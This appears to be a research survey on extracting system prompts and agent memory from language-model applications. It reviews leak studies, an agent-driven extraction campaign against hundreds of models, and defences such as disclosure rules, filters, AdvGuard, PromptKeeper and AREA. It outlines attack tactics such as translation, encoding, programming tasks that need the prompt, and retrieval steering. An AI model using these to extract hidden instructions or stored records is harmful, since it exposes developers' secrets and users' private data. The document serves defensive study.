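About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had an instruction against disclosure. Yang and colleagues attribute its failure to attention drift. They could read only the prompts that leaked, so nobody knows how many of the other 136 applications had such an instruction. Even so, at least 80% of the applications with one leaked. If all 136 had one, then 553 of the 689 applications with an instruction leaked, as did every application without one. If none of the 136 had one, the instruction prevented no leaks.

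Two studies found even higher rates among the custom GPTs on OpenAI's platform. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reported that more than 98.8% of 10,000 GPTs disclosed their instructions in response to at least one request, and half of the rest did so in a longer conversation. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) covered 14,904 GPTs and reported that 92.2% were vulnerable.

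The 92.2% seems to be based on far fewer GPTs than that. The study's counts for each category add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,650 GPTs, or 92.9%, a figure that also appears in the paper. The sample is smaller than the full collection because Ogundoyin and colleagues used only 200 GPTs from each of two catch-all categories, which together held most of it. They also scored each reply only as vulnerable or not, which doesn't show how much of the prompt it contained. Still, the sample is large, and the rate varied little between categories, from 89% for image-making GPTs to 95% for programming ones.

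### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the prompts they recovered. The last column of the table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of applications.

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Number out of 1,064 |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool inputs | 5.1% | 54 |
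| Knowledge-base content, such as private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Confidential internal instructions | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

The last five rows add up to 15.1%, and one application can appear in several of them, so at least 84.9% of the leaks exposed the application's instructions and nothing else on the list.

The exceptions could be serious. The personal data included phone numbers and home addresses, and the access secrets included API keys, which work like passwords and let software use a service at the key holder's expense. One popular travel planner had a key for Amap, a Chinese mapping service, in its prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the developer's account. The developer cancelled the key after hearing from the researchers.

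The confidential internal instructions came mainly from one platform and contained its rules for resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection. These rules might be more useful to an attacker than any one developer's prompt, because they probably also protect other applications on that platform.

Some of this material can leak even if the prompt doesn't. Developers can upload documents for a GPT to consult, and Ogundoyin and colleagues note that users can download those files if the GPT's code tool is switched on.

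### A random string in 363 models

Applications on a platform usually share a few underlying models, so surveying applications reveals little about the many other models a developer could choose. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested models directly in a project called Nevan, published in November 2026. On 6 October they fixed a list of 363 models available through OpenRouter. They gave each a short system prompt containing a random string of 16 letters and digits, with an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent then tried to obtain the string, with a person steering it part of the time. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only if a reply contained the exact string.

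The agent obtained the string from 296 models, or 82%. Another 17 were unavailable or couldn't hold a text conversation, and the researchers list the remaining 50 as pending. Early on, requests prepared in advance worked on 234 models, and techniques the agent found in the research literature worked on two more. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and added 59. After that, the person steered it through the hardest cases, and roughly 2,700 conversations produced one more.

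If a reply contains a random secret planted in the prompt, the model must have copied it from the context, which removes the main doubt about extractions from real products. *Just Ask* had given up on random secrets, but Nevan's agent obtained one from both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the four models that *Just Ask* tested with planted prompts. The difficulty may therefore have come from JustAsk's methods, or from the larger prompts around its secrets, rather than from the models.

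The 50 pending models include many of the newest from the large American companies, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. They withstood requests that worked on hundreds of others, which is some evidence that their makers have improved them. Other requests, or the same ones repeated more often, might still work.

The number of attempts matters because models vary their replies. The final stage averaged about 50 conversations per pending model. A model that disclosed the string in one conversation out of 100 would still have about a 60% chance of not disclosing it in any of 50. This calculation assumes that all attempts were equally likely to succeed, which they were not. An attacker could also easily make many more than 50 attempts.

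Another reason for caution is that GPT-5 is on the pending list, although its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both disclosed the string. OpenAI may have made the later models worse at keeping secrets, but chance or the choice of requests could also explain the difference. The scoring can also miss leaks. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro disclosed part of the string but stayed on the pending list because only an exact match counted. The researchers also found that this model behaved in a way that might let an attacker check guesses against the hidden text.

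According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, a success shows that a model followed a user's request over an explicit system instruction at least once. It doesn't show how often the model would do so, because the agent moved on to the remaining models after each success. French accounts for 119 of the successes because the agent tried it first, when the easiest models were still on the list.

The string also had no meaning. A model might be less likely to reveal the same characters if a note said they opened a customer database, because its training could include refusals to hand over credentials. Extracting a meaningless string therefore doesn't prove that the model would disclose a password. It also doesn't show that the model would accurately recite a prompt of several thousand tokens, or that a request would get past the filters in a finished product.

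Failure to obtain the code is just as hard to interpret. The system prompt protected only the code, so a pending model could have disclosed the rest of the prompt without that counting as a leak. Guarding one short string is also easier than guarding a whole set of instructions that the model has to act on. Acme couldn't conclude from a model's pending status that it would keep the refund rules private.

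### Whether a leak is a security failure

Yang and colleagues regard the system prompt as intellectual property and its disclosure as a security problem. Many of the developers they contacted had expected their prompts to stay private and were surprised that users could extract them. Copying is the most obvious risk. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues report that public collections on GitHub, a code-sharing site, now hold prompts that strangers extracted from more than 30 AI products, including Cursor and Replit.

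A leaked prompt can also help with a later attack. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 report on the programming assistant Windsurf, in which an attacker could use details from the prompt to abuse a poorly protected tool and steal configuration files. They also cite a 2024 vulnerability in an email assistant, where crafted messages could expose the system prompt and bypass the controls on the assistant's behavior. In both cases the worst damage required another weakness, in the tool or in the controls, which the leak made easier to find or exploit. Fixing that weakness would have prevented most of the harm even if the prompt had become public.

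The security organisation OWASP takes a similar view in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It says the real risk comes from putting passwords in the prompt, or from relying on the model to decide who may do what, rather than from disclosure itself. It adds that people can infer many of a product's restrictions without seeing the prompt.

In one of OWASP's examples, a bank chatbot's prompt limits each customer to $5,000 in transfers a day. OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. That should be possible only if nothing outside the prompt enforces the limit. If the bank's own software rejects transfers above the limit, knowing the figure gains the attacker almost nothing. Otherwise, a customer might talk the chatbot into a larger transfer without seeing the prompt.

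Something similar happened in 2023 at a car dealership in Watsonville, California. A customer told the sales chatbot to agree with anything customers said, and it accepted an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe. The customer didn't need to extract any instructions, because the chatbot would follow new ones.

OWASP kept this view in its 2026 list, published in August. According to SC Media, the new list ranks hidden context exposure eighth of ten, down from seventh for the narrower 2025 entry on system prompt leakage. Prompt injection is still first. OWASP (2026) says it drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion, so the low ranking is modest evidence that exposed prompts cause less trouble than most of the other listed risks.

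Eric, who summarized the new entry for developers, reports that OWASP classes hidden context exposure as an amplifier, a problem that can make other attacks worse without necessarily starting them or causing the final harm. The entry covers inferring or reconstructing hidden text as well as extracting it. Read literally, it would include a customer noticing that Acme's agent always refers refunds to staff. Such a broad definition is useful for planning because it encourages developers to assume that people will find out the rules, but it is less useful for counting failures because nearly every product would have one.

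OWASP's advice deals well with passwords and permissions, which developers can keep out of the prompt, but less well with copying. Acme can store its mapping key elsewhere and have its payment software enforce the refund rule, but the model still has to read instructions for doing its job. Every prompt that Yang and colleagues recovered contained instructions of this kind.

How much a leaked prompt is worth to a competitor depends on what else the product contains. A custom GPT may be little more than its prompt, but Acme's agent also depends on order records and staff, which a competitor would not get from the prompt. Yang and colleagues measured how closely recovered text resembled the original, and they acknowledge that this doesn't show how useful the text is to an attacker. They suggest testing whether extracted prompts help people clone applications. Without such tests, estimates of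 the commercial damage are mostly guesswork.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, whose chatbot answers doctors' medical questions, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used prompt injection to obtain the chatbot's system prompt, and claimed the prompt as a trade secret. US law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. OWASP's advice makes it harder to argue that telling the model not to reveal its prompt is enough. A court might still give some weight to such an instruction even if it fails, because it shows the person asking that the company regards the prompt as confidential.

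### How vendors rate the reports

All six platforms in the survey acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability and recognised the researchers through their bug bounty schemes. The other four gave no formal rating. The two ratings support the view that leaks are a security matter, but the reports covered leaked credentials and personal data as well as ordinary instructions, so it's unclear how either company would rate the leak of a prompt that held nothing sensitive.

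Yang and colleagues also quote OpenAI's public policy that "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program", because such issues are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly. The policy concerns model safety in general, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI considers a leaked prompt harmful. But OpenAI's reason does apply to prompt leaks. A programmer can repair a faulty permission check and confirm that it works, whereas training a model to refuse one extraction request doesn't ensure that it will refuse a different one.

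Responsibility for leaks is also unclear. The developer writes the prompt, but the platform chooses which models to offer and how to separate the prompt from the user's messages. Yang and colleagues reported most of the leaks to the platforms because they saw the weakness there. Many developers can't change the model or add a filter, but they can remove a password from a prompt, and some did so after the researchers contacted them.

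### Companies that publish their prompts

xAI has published system prompts for Grok, and Anthropic has done so for its Claude chat assistant. These companies evidently think they can disclose at least part of a prompt without serious harm. Their example is less reassuring for a small firm that rents its model, because a competitor who reads the firm's prompt can rent the same model, which isn't true of someone who only has Grok's prompt.

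A published prompt may also be only a small part of what a company's products use. The day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny posted what appeared to be the system prompt and tool definitions from the programming agent Claude Code. The text ran to 953,659 characters, while Anthropic had published 31,881 for the new model, according to 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), a Chinese news article. The article concludes that the company had kept more than 920,000 characters hidden.

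The comparison is misleading because the two texts come from different products. Anthropic had published the prompt for its chat assistant, while the leaked text came from an agent with many more abilities. About 330,000 characters of the leaked text described 128 tools, and another 428,000 were manuals for 44 kinds of task, such as editing a spreadsheet or phoning a restaurant to book a table. The remaining 196,000, roughly, covered the model's general behaviour, memory and safety. Even that part is about six times as long as the published prompt, but some of the difference may be due to what the agent does rather than what Anthropic wanted to conceal.

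It is also unclear whether the model ever read the whole text at once. At roughly four characters per token, the text would take up about 240,000 tokens, nearly a quarter of the model's context window. The software may add a manual only when a task needs it. Some of the text could also have come from Claude Code's program files rather than the model's replies. The article includes no confirmation from Anthropic that the text is complete or genuine.

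If the leaked text is genuine, some passages are more useful to an attacker than others. The article says commands for deleting files on a user's computer return an error by default. An attacker gains little from knowing this if the software enforces it. Under another rule, Claude must refuse to transfer money even when the user authorises it. If only the model enforces that rule, knowing the exact wording could help someone plan a way around it.

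Ordinary users may also want such text published. According to 凤凰网, Claude has an instruction not to use phrases such as "according to my memory" when it draws on stored information about a user, because the user might feel watched. Someone whose assistant keeps records of earlier conversations could reasonably want to know about that instruction.

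## Defences for system prompts, and what they cost

To try to protect its prompt, Acme could tell the model to keep it private, block suspicious messages before the model reads them, check replies before customers see them, or replace the readable prompt with something the model can't quote. Its choice depends partly on its access to the model, because a company that rents its model can add text and filters but usually can't alter the model's inputs below the level of text. It also depends on how much each defence would worsen the service for ordinary customers.

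### Rules in the prompt

Developers need no special access to add a rule against disclosure, and many already use one. *Just Ask* describes a controlled test of such rules on four models, using the planted prompts described earlier. One version of each prompt had no rule. Another ended with a one-sentence request not to share the configuration. A third ended with about 2,500 characters that listed JustAsk's own extraction techniques and gave the model a refusal to use if it spotted one. The table shows the embedding similarity between the extracted and planted prompts.

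| Model | No rule | One sentence | Detailed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the single sentence reduced similarity by 6.0% and the detailed rule by 18.4%. Every score stayed above 0.5, but the planted prompts resembled the models' usual descriptions of themselves, so the scores don't support the researchers' conclusion that attackers could still extract substantial information. The researchers report no test with the prompts removed, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.587 similarity score is due to leakage.

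Other studies show how large the generic part can be. Jiang and colleagues sent 16 known extraction requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The replies averaged 0.91 similarity to the real prompt, but they still scored 0.73 when the model had no prompt. Refusals can resemble a prompt too. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a judge found almost no leakage in Llama 2's replies, but they still averaged 0.41 because the model explained at length why it was refusing. These studies used different prompts and may have used different embeddings, so their baselines can't be subtracted directly from the scores in *Just Ask*.

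The rules may therefore have worked better than the percentages suggest. If generic resemblance accounted for 0.45 of each average score, the detailed rule would have reduced the remainder from 0.269 to 0.137, or by about half. But that rule had an unusual advantage, because it described the techniques the attacker was about to use.

Das and colleagues got much more varied results with three fixed, handwritten attacks. A single rule reduced the attacks' success rate to zero on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 but left it between 65% and 75% on Gemma 2. Placing rules both before and after the prompt, known as a sandwich defence, left it between 19% and 68% on Gemma 2. A success rate of zero does not rule out leaks, since a good paraphrase of half the prompt could have fallen below the study's similarity threshold. The single-rule figures may also contain an error, because for each model and collection of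 prompts they are identical to the last decimal across all three attacks.

Developers can also automate the search for a better rule. Jawad and Brunel have a language model repeatedly revise a short protective suffix to reduce leakage without making the answers much less useful. This requires only black-box access. However, the suffix works only if the model obeys it, so the right message might still override it.

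### Screening messages

A filter that checks customers' messages first can be used with any model, but it has to recognise extraction requests. When Jiang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to find and rewrite suspicious messages, average similarity fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. In one case, the filter removed an order to ignore earlier instructions but left the harmless-looking task that would make the model recite them. Detectors built for prompt injection may not help much either. DataSentinel caught 38.3% of the extraction requests Yang and colleagues tested it on. It is designed to detect attempts to replace the model's task, and many extraction requests don't try to replace it.

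In October 2026, Nayan and colleagues described AdvGuard, which examines a whole session as well as each message. It works in four steps:

1. A small classifier gives each message a risk score from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard blocks any message that scores above 0.8.
2. AdvGuard computes an embedding for each remaining message and links it to the most similar earlier message in the session, provided they are similar enough. The researchers set this threshold using 10,000 ordinary queries.
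3. Linked messages form clusters, and each cluster's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Five messages joined by links of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 would score 3.2. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high scores.
4. A neural network examines the pattern of links in those clusters. If the pattern looks like extraction and not an ordinary series of follow-up questions, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

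The last step is there because customers also send similar messages for innocent reasons. Someone revising a complaint letter may send a dozen, which would form a high-scoring cluster.

When the researchers mixed one attack query with every nine ordinary ones, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the ordinary queries. They also placed it in front of four small open models and tested it against PLeak and LeakAgent, two automated attacks that adjusted their queries based on the replies. The attacks recovered 73% to 95% of prompts exactly when there was no defence, and at most 1% with AdvGuard. AdvGuard added an average of about 33 milliseconds per message, too little for a customer to notice.

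AdvGuard is well suited to these attacks because they send many related queries. However, it analyses a cluster only once the cluster contains 30 messages. The two-turn attack that Agarwal and colleagues tested and the eleven-turn conversation that *Just Ask* reports with GPT-5.2-Codex would both end before that. In such cases, AdvGuard depends on its classifier for single messages, which caught at least 95% of attack queries in one set of tests but only 69% in another. An attacker could also spread the queries over several accounts, which Nayan and colleagues left outside their threat model.

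Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many customers when attacks are rare. In tests with realistic conversations, AdvGuard wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of ordinary queries. Suppose Acme gets 10,000 messages a day, 10 of which are attacks, and the filter wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The filter would block about 200 ordinary messages a day to stop 10 attacks.

### Screening replies

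A reply filter can look for the prompt itself, so it doesn't have to infer the customer's intent. The simplest kind compares the text of each reply with the prompt and blocks close matches. Das and colleagues tested such a filter on 45 combinations of model, attack and prompt collection, and it reduced the attacks' success rate to 5% or less in 40 of them. The other five all used a collection of very short prompts, where one attack on Llama 3 still succeeded 32% of the time.

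A filter that looks for the prompt's exact words fails when the model changes the wording. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt, and concluded that such filters can't prevent extraction in general. A French translation of an English prompt shares almost no five-word sequences with it, and an encoded copy shares none. A strict filter can also block good answers. If Acme's prompt contains the wording of its returns policy, a customer who asks about returns should probably see that wording.

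Comparing meaning instead of wording helps only partly. Jiang and colleagues tried a filter that compared embeddings, and average similarity on Llama fell from 0.91 to 0.79, still above the 0.73 for a model with no prompt. The embedding model was trained mainly on English text, so a French translation of the prompt could look unrelated to the original. A multilingual embedding model might fix that, but some other transformation could still get past the filter.

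Blocking a reply can itself disclose part of the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an email assistant whose prompt limits drafts to 100 words. An attacker can get the assistant to repeat a series of sentences, each stating a different word limit. The filter lets the wrong guesses through and blocks those close to the truth, which reveals the limit.

PromptKeeper, the defence that Jiang and colleagues propose, replaces a suspicious reply instead of blocking it. It first measures how predictable the reply was to the model. For a reply r of n tokens to a query q under the prompt p, this is the average

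M(r) = (1/n) Σ_i log Pr(r_i | p, q, r_1, …, r_{i−1})

PromptKeeper compares this number with two distributions prepared in advance. One comes from replies that the model gave with the prompt, and the other from replies it gave without it. If g_with and g_without are the corresponding probability densities, the test uses their ratio:

Λ = g_with(M(r)) / g_without(M(r))

A low ratio means the reply looks like one the model could have given without the prompt, so PromptKeeper sends it to the customer. Otherwise it discards the reply and has the model answer again with a dummy prompt, about as long as the real one but with only generic instructions. In the standard setting, the cutoff should let through about 5% of the replies that depend on the prompt. The customer gets a normal-looking answer either way, so the email assistant would repeat the right guess just as it repeats the wrong ones.

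Against the 16 extraction requests, PromptKeeper reduced average similarity on Llama to 0.73, almost exactly the score with no system prompt. Word overlap fell from 56% to 13%, the same as with no prompt. This is much better evidence than a similarity score alone, because comparing the results with the no-prompt scores shows that the defence left almost nothing to remove.

PromptKeeper needs the probability of every token in the reply, which many commercial services don't provide. It also works best with a fixed prompt. If an agent's privileged context changes with every retrieved document, PromptKeeper would have to estimate new distributions each time. Jiang and colleagues suggest preparing the distributions in advance for a limited set of prompt templates, or approximating them with a smaller model.

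PromptKeeper can also replace good answers, because it looks for replies that depend on the prompt, and a good answer from Acme's agent should depend on it. Whenever PromptKeeper flags a correct answer about refunds, the customer gets a new one from a model that was not given the refund rule. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how well the replies followed the prompt, and found that PromptKeeper offered a good balance between privacy and usefulness. Yang and colleagues found a much greater loss of usefulness.

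### Replacing or reinforcing the prompt

A model can't recite a text that isn't in its context. Several defences therefore replace the readable prompt with numbers meant to affect the model's answers in the same way. Prompt obfuscation searches for a replacement that makes the model answer a set of example queries as it would with the original. ProxyPrompt optimizes a substitute for the prompt's embeddings, and SysVec adds a learned vector partway through the model's layers. *Just Ask* notes that ProxyPrompt requires the model's weights and the ability to supply embeddings in place of text, so a developer who rents access to a model can't add it without the provider's help.

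*Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) tested the first of these methods with the 105 requests from Zhang and colleagues. The requests often extracted the full text of ordinary prompts. When the prompt was obfuscated, one example reply contained only a short description of the model's role and left out the critical instructions.

These replacements can lose instructions that the example queries don't trigger. If none of Acme's example queries mentioned a recalled kettle, the replacement might lose the special rule for recalls. The replacements also can't stop anyone from inferring the prompt from ordinary answers, because they are designed to keep those answers the same.

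Yang and colleagues developed an alternative called AREA (attention re-anchoring). It keeps the original prompt and a rule against disclosure, and inserts a few trained vectors, called a soft prompt, between the rule and the customer's message. The vectors are meant to counteract the attention drift the researchers had observed in leaking models. The training has three aims, each with its own loss.

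The first is to make the model attend to the rule. Let A_def be the average attention that the first token of the reply gives to each token of the rule, and A_usr the same average for the customer's message. The loss is essentially

L_t = −log(A_def / A_usr)

It is zero when the two averages are equal and becomes negative as the rule gains attention. The researchers compute it only on ordinary messages, so that the vectors don't simply learn to recognise particular attacks. A second loss, L_b, trains the model to give a set refusal to extraction requests. A third, L_u, penalises changes in the probabilities of its answers to ordinary messages. Training looks for the vectors that minimize

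λ_t L_t + λ_b L_b + λ_u L_u

where the three weights λ set the balance between the aims. The model's own weights stay the same. The researchers used only 200 general questions and 20 extraction requests for training, and one prompt took about nine minutes on a single high-end graphics processor. Prompt obfuscation took about 31 to 39 minutes. Like the replacement methods, AREA needs access to the model's weights and has to run again for every new prompt.

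### Protection against usability

Yang and colleagues built LeakBench to compare defences. It contains 50 system prompts, 200 extraction requests for each model and about 5,000 ordinary queries. They tested seven existing defences on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A language model rated leakage from 1 to 10, and also rated the quality of the answers to ordinary queries and how well the defence preserved the application's normal behaviour. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1. The first four defences add text to the system prompt. The last two rows come from a later test on the same benchmark.

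| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality | Normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 6.02 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated prefix | 5.63 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Fake prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Only local lookup | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| Rule against disclosure only | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
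| Rule with AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The defences that only added text kept the application useful but allowed a lot of leakage. Prompt obfuscation and SysVec almost eliminated leakage but made the answers much worse. With Llama 3.1, PromptKeeper did badly on both leakage and answer quality. With the other two models, it reduced leakage to about 2.5, but answer quality also fell, to 3.99 and 4.45. Yang and colleagues blame false alarms. PromptKeeper replaces many harmless answers because answers to open-ended questions vary more in predictability than its design allows for.

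AREA balanced protection and usability best. It leaked far less than the rule alone, and its answer quality was only about half a point lower. Its advantage over the other methods held on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. However, AREA's developers also designed the benchmark, and a language model assigned most of the scores. The developers acknowledge that combining protection and usability differently could change the size of AREA's lead.

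A benchmark average can also hide the failure of a particular kind of instruction. Yang and colleagues built three agents on a larger Qwen model and attacked them at different points in a conversation. Prompt obfuscation worked well for an agent that mainly had to maintain a persona, but it disrupted an agent with many complex rules and made another unreliable at retrieving documents. AREA left all three working about as well as they had with no defence. Acme's agent is more like the rule-following and retrieval agents than the persona agent.

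The researchers also attacked AREA using knowledge of how it works. Requests designed to defeat it scored at most 1.34 for leakage, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 on an undefended model. They then had a language model revise its requests over many rounds, and leakage rose slightly when it could see only the replies. In a deliberately unrealistic test, they picked its best requests by comparing the replies with the real prompt. After 90 rounds, embedding similarity reached about 0.67, mostly through paraphrases and general restatements. Changing the balance between AREA's training aims restored some protection, but Yang and colleagues describe the method as a mitigation without absolute guarantees.

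### Attackers who keep trying

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations against a more persistent attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three made-up credentials in a system prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro and switched off the model's built-in safety filters. A second copy of Gemini sent ten attacks per round, kept the most successful ones and revised them. The table shows how many rounds passed before a reply scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, which normally meant that it contained all three credentials.

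| Defence | Rounds until near-complete disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening of messages | 39 |
| Rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Labels ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Rules before and after the prompt | 277 |
| Exact-text filter on replies | None in 500 |
| All of these combined | None in 500 |
| All except the reply filter | None in 500 |

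Short tests would have been badly misleading. The sandwich defence leaked only one fragment in the first 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, so a developer who stopped there would have thought it nearly perfect. The attacks typically got almost nothing for a long time and then succeeded suddenly, often by giving the model a programming task that needed the prompt as an input. The exact ranking of the defences means little, because how long a single search for a working attack takes depends heavily on luck.

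Deep and colleagues conclude that the reply filter was the only defence that worked, but their method almost guaranteed that result. The filter blocked replies containing text from the system prompt, and the scoring counted a leak only when a reply contained such text. If the model encoded a credential or spelled it out with spaces, the reply would pass the filter and not be counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge that both checks miss encoded and reworded leaks. They also didn't measure how often the filter blocked ordinary answers. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

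The combination without a reply filter leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, with a worst score of 0.10. Revealing one credential would have scored 0.30, so no credential appeared in readable form. Five defences that each failed alone therefore protected all three credentials when combined, at least in this one run. Agents can't rely on this result holding indefinitely, but layering defences does seem to make attacks harder.

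### Training models to keep prompts private

Only a model's maker can change how reliably it follows rules. In their test, Deep and colleagues used labels only to tell Gemini that the system prompt had priority, whereas hierarchy training teaches a model to act on that ranking. Even after OpenAI's further training in 2026, GPT-5 Mini scored only 0.91 against attacks on developer messages. If that score reflects the share of attacks resisted, about one in eleven still succeeds, and an attacker can make many attempts.

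This kind of training also works best when the developer has written a rule to enforce. Deep and colleagues planted the same three credentials in three models with their usual safety settings and no added defence. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to disclose all three credentials in one reply. The researchers credit Claude's built-in resistance, and they may be right, but each model was attacked by a copy of itself, so Claude may also have been a less effective attacker.

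In the November 2026 test by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, many of the newest models from large American companies did not reveal a secret when explicitly ordered not to.

### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

None of these defences is reliable enough to protect a password. Deep and colleagues recommend moving sensitive operations to separate services that the model can call as tools, so that the credentials never enter its context. For example, Acme's agent could request a route from a mapping service. The software that makes the call would add the key and return only the route to the model.

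Rules about who may do what, such as the bank's transfer limit, need the same treatment. Acme's prompt can still tell the agent that staff must approve refunds, so that it gives customers the right answer, but the payment software should enforce the rule. That software should take the customer's identity from the login, not from the model's output, which a customer may be able to influence.

These checks have to run where customers can't change them. Swept AI has seen products that stored their prompts in code running in the user's browser, where anyone could edit them with standard developer tools. A reply filter in the browser would be just as easy to bypass.

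If a credential has to stay in the prompt for a while, an exact-text filter is worth adding. No customer has a legitimate reason to receive an API key, so blocking it doesn't interfere with ordinary use. The filter is less suited to instructions, because the agent may need to explain them and a paraphrase may be enough for an attacker. For instructions, a short rule has little downside, and stronger protection makes sense only if copying them would do real damage. Records about other customers need the same protection as credentials, and the software should check who is asking before it puts any of them in the context.

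## How the same threat model applies to an agent's stored memory

Suppose Acme's support agent has a note that a customer returned a toaster in March, and retrieves it while answering another customer. The note is now in the context along with the system prompt, and the second customer can try to make the agent repeat the note. This resembles prompt extraction, but the attacker also has to influence which records the agent retrieves.

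### The step in symbols

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, describe an agent whose memory M holds m records. Each record is a pair (q_i, s_i), where q_i is something a user once asked and s_i is the agent's solution, such as a piece of code or a series of clicks. When a new query q arrives, the agent's software scores each stored query with a similarity function f(q, q_i) and retrieves the k records that score highest:

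E(q, M) = {(q_i, s_i) : f(q, q_i) is among the k highest}

The software then joins the system prompt C, the retrieved records and the new query, and the model writes a solution s:

LLM(C || E(q, M) || q) = s

The symbol || means placing one text after another. Finally, the agent carries out the solution with its tools T, which produces the output o:

o = Execute(s, T)

The agent uses the records as worked examples. If it once found a cheap kettle in an online shop, it can follow similar steps to find a toaster. If the new solution works, the agent may add the request and its solution to memory.

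In the notation for prompt extraction, C || E(q, M) replaces the fixed hidden text p, and the retrieved part, E(q, M), changes with q. But once the agent has retrieved a record, the model reads it just as it reads the system prompt, so the record is privileged context too.

The attacker's goal also changes. Someone extracting a prompt combines many replies into one guess at one text. Someone extracting memory wants as many different records as possible. If Q_j is the set of stored queries that the j-th reply reveals, then n attempts yield

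Q = Q_1 ∪ Q_2 ∪ … ∪ Q_n

and the attacker tries to make Q as large as possible. Wang, He and colleagues count only the stored queries because those hold the private details, and anyone who has a query can easily reproduce the agent's solution to it.

### What retrieval changes for the attacker

One successful request can disclose an entire system prompt, but one query can reveal at most the k records that the agent retrieves from memory. If Acme's agent has 10,000 notes and retrieves three at a time, 100 successful queries reveal at most 300 notes, or 3% of the store, and fewer if some notes come up more than once.

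The software uses an attack query to select records, and the model reads the same query as an instruction. If every query asks the agent to disclose what it has retrieved, the queries resemble one another and tend to retrieve the same records.

Retrieval also makes it harder for an attacker to tell invented text from copied text. In prompt extraction, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated agreement between the answers to differently worded requests as a sign that the model was copying. With stored memory, differently worded requests may retrieve different records, so two accurate copies can have nothing in common. The attacker could avoid this by repeating the exact query, but matching answers would not rule out invention, because a model can invent the same text twice.

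An agent may output actions instead of text. An agent that operates a website searches and clicks, so a request to print stored records doesn't match its usual actions. The attacker has to get the agent to put the records somewhere the attacker can see them.

A memory leak can also harm different people than a system prompt leak does. The developer writes the system prompt and can remove a password from it, but users add to the memory as they use the agent, and the developer may never read what they wrote. Wang, He and colleagues give the example of a clinician who asks an agent about a patient's treatment. An insurer that obtained the query could use it to charge the patient more, even though the patient may never have used the agent.

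### Document stores

Researchers first studied this kind of attack on assistants that retrieve documents, a design called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An agent's memory often uses the same design, as Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*.

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote attack queries that combined text to steer retrieval towards certain documents with an instruction telling the model to reproduce what it had retrieved. They tested these queries on assistants that retrieved two documents per query, using 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients.

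With GPT-3.5 and the email collection, 250 queries retrieved 452 different emails and produced 208 outputs that closely resembled retrieved text. That is 46% of the emails retrieved but only about 0.04% of the collection. In a separate test, 250 queries aimed at personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses obtained 205 of them.

The two parts of the query interfered with each other. When Zeng and colleagues made the instruction very long, the queries retrieved fewer distinct documents, probably because the same instruction made up most of each query. With a very short instruction or none, the queries retrieved a wider range of documents, but the model copied little of the retrieved text.

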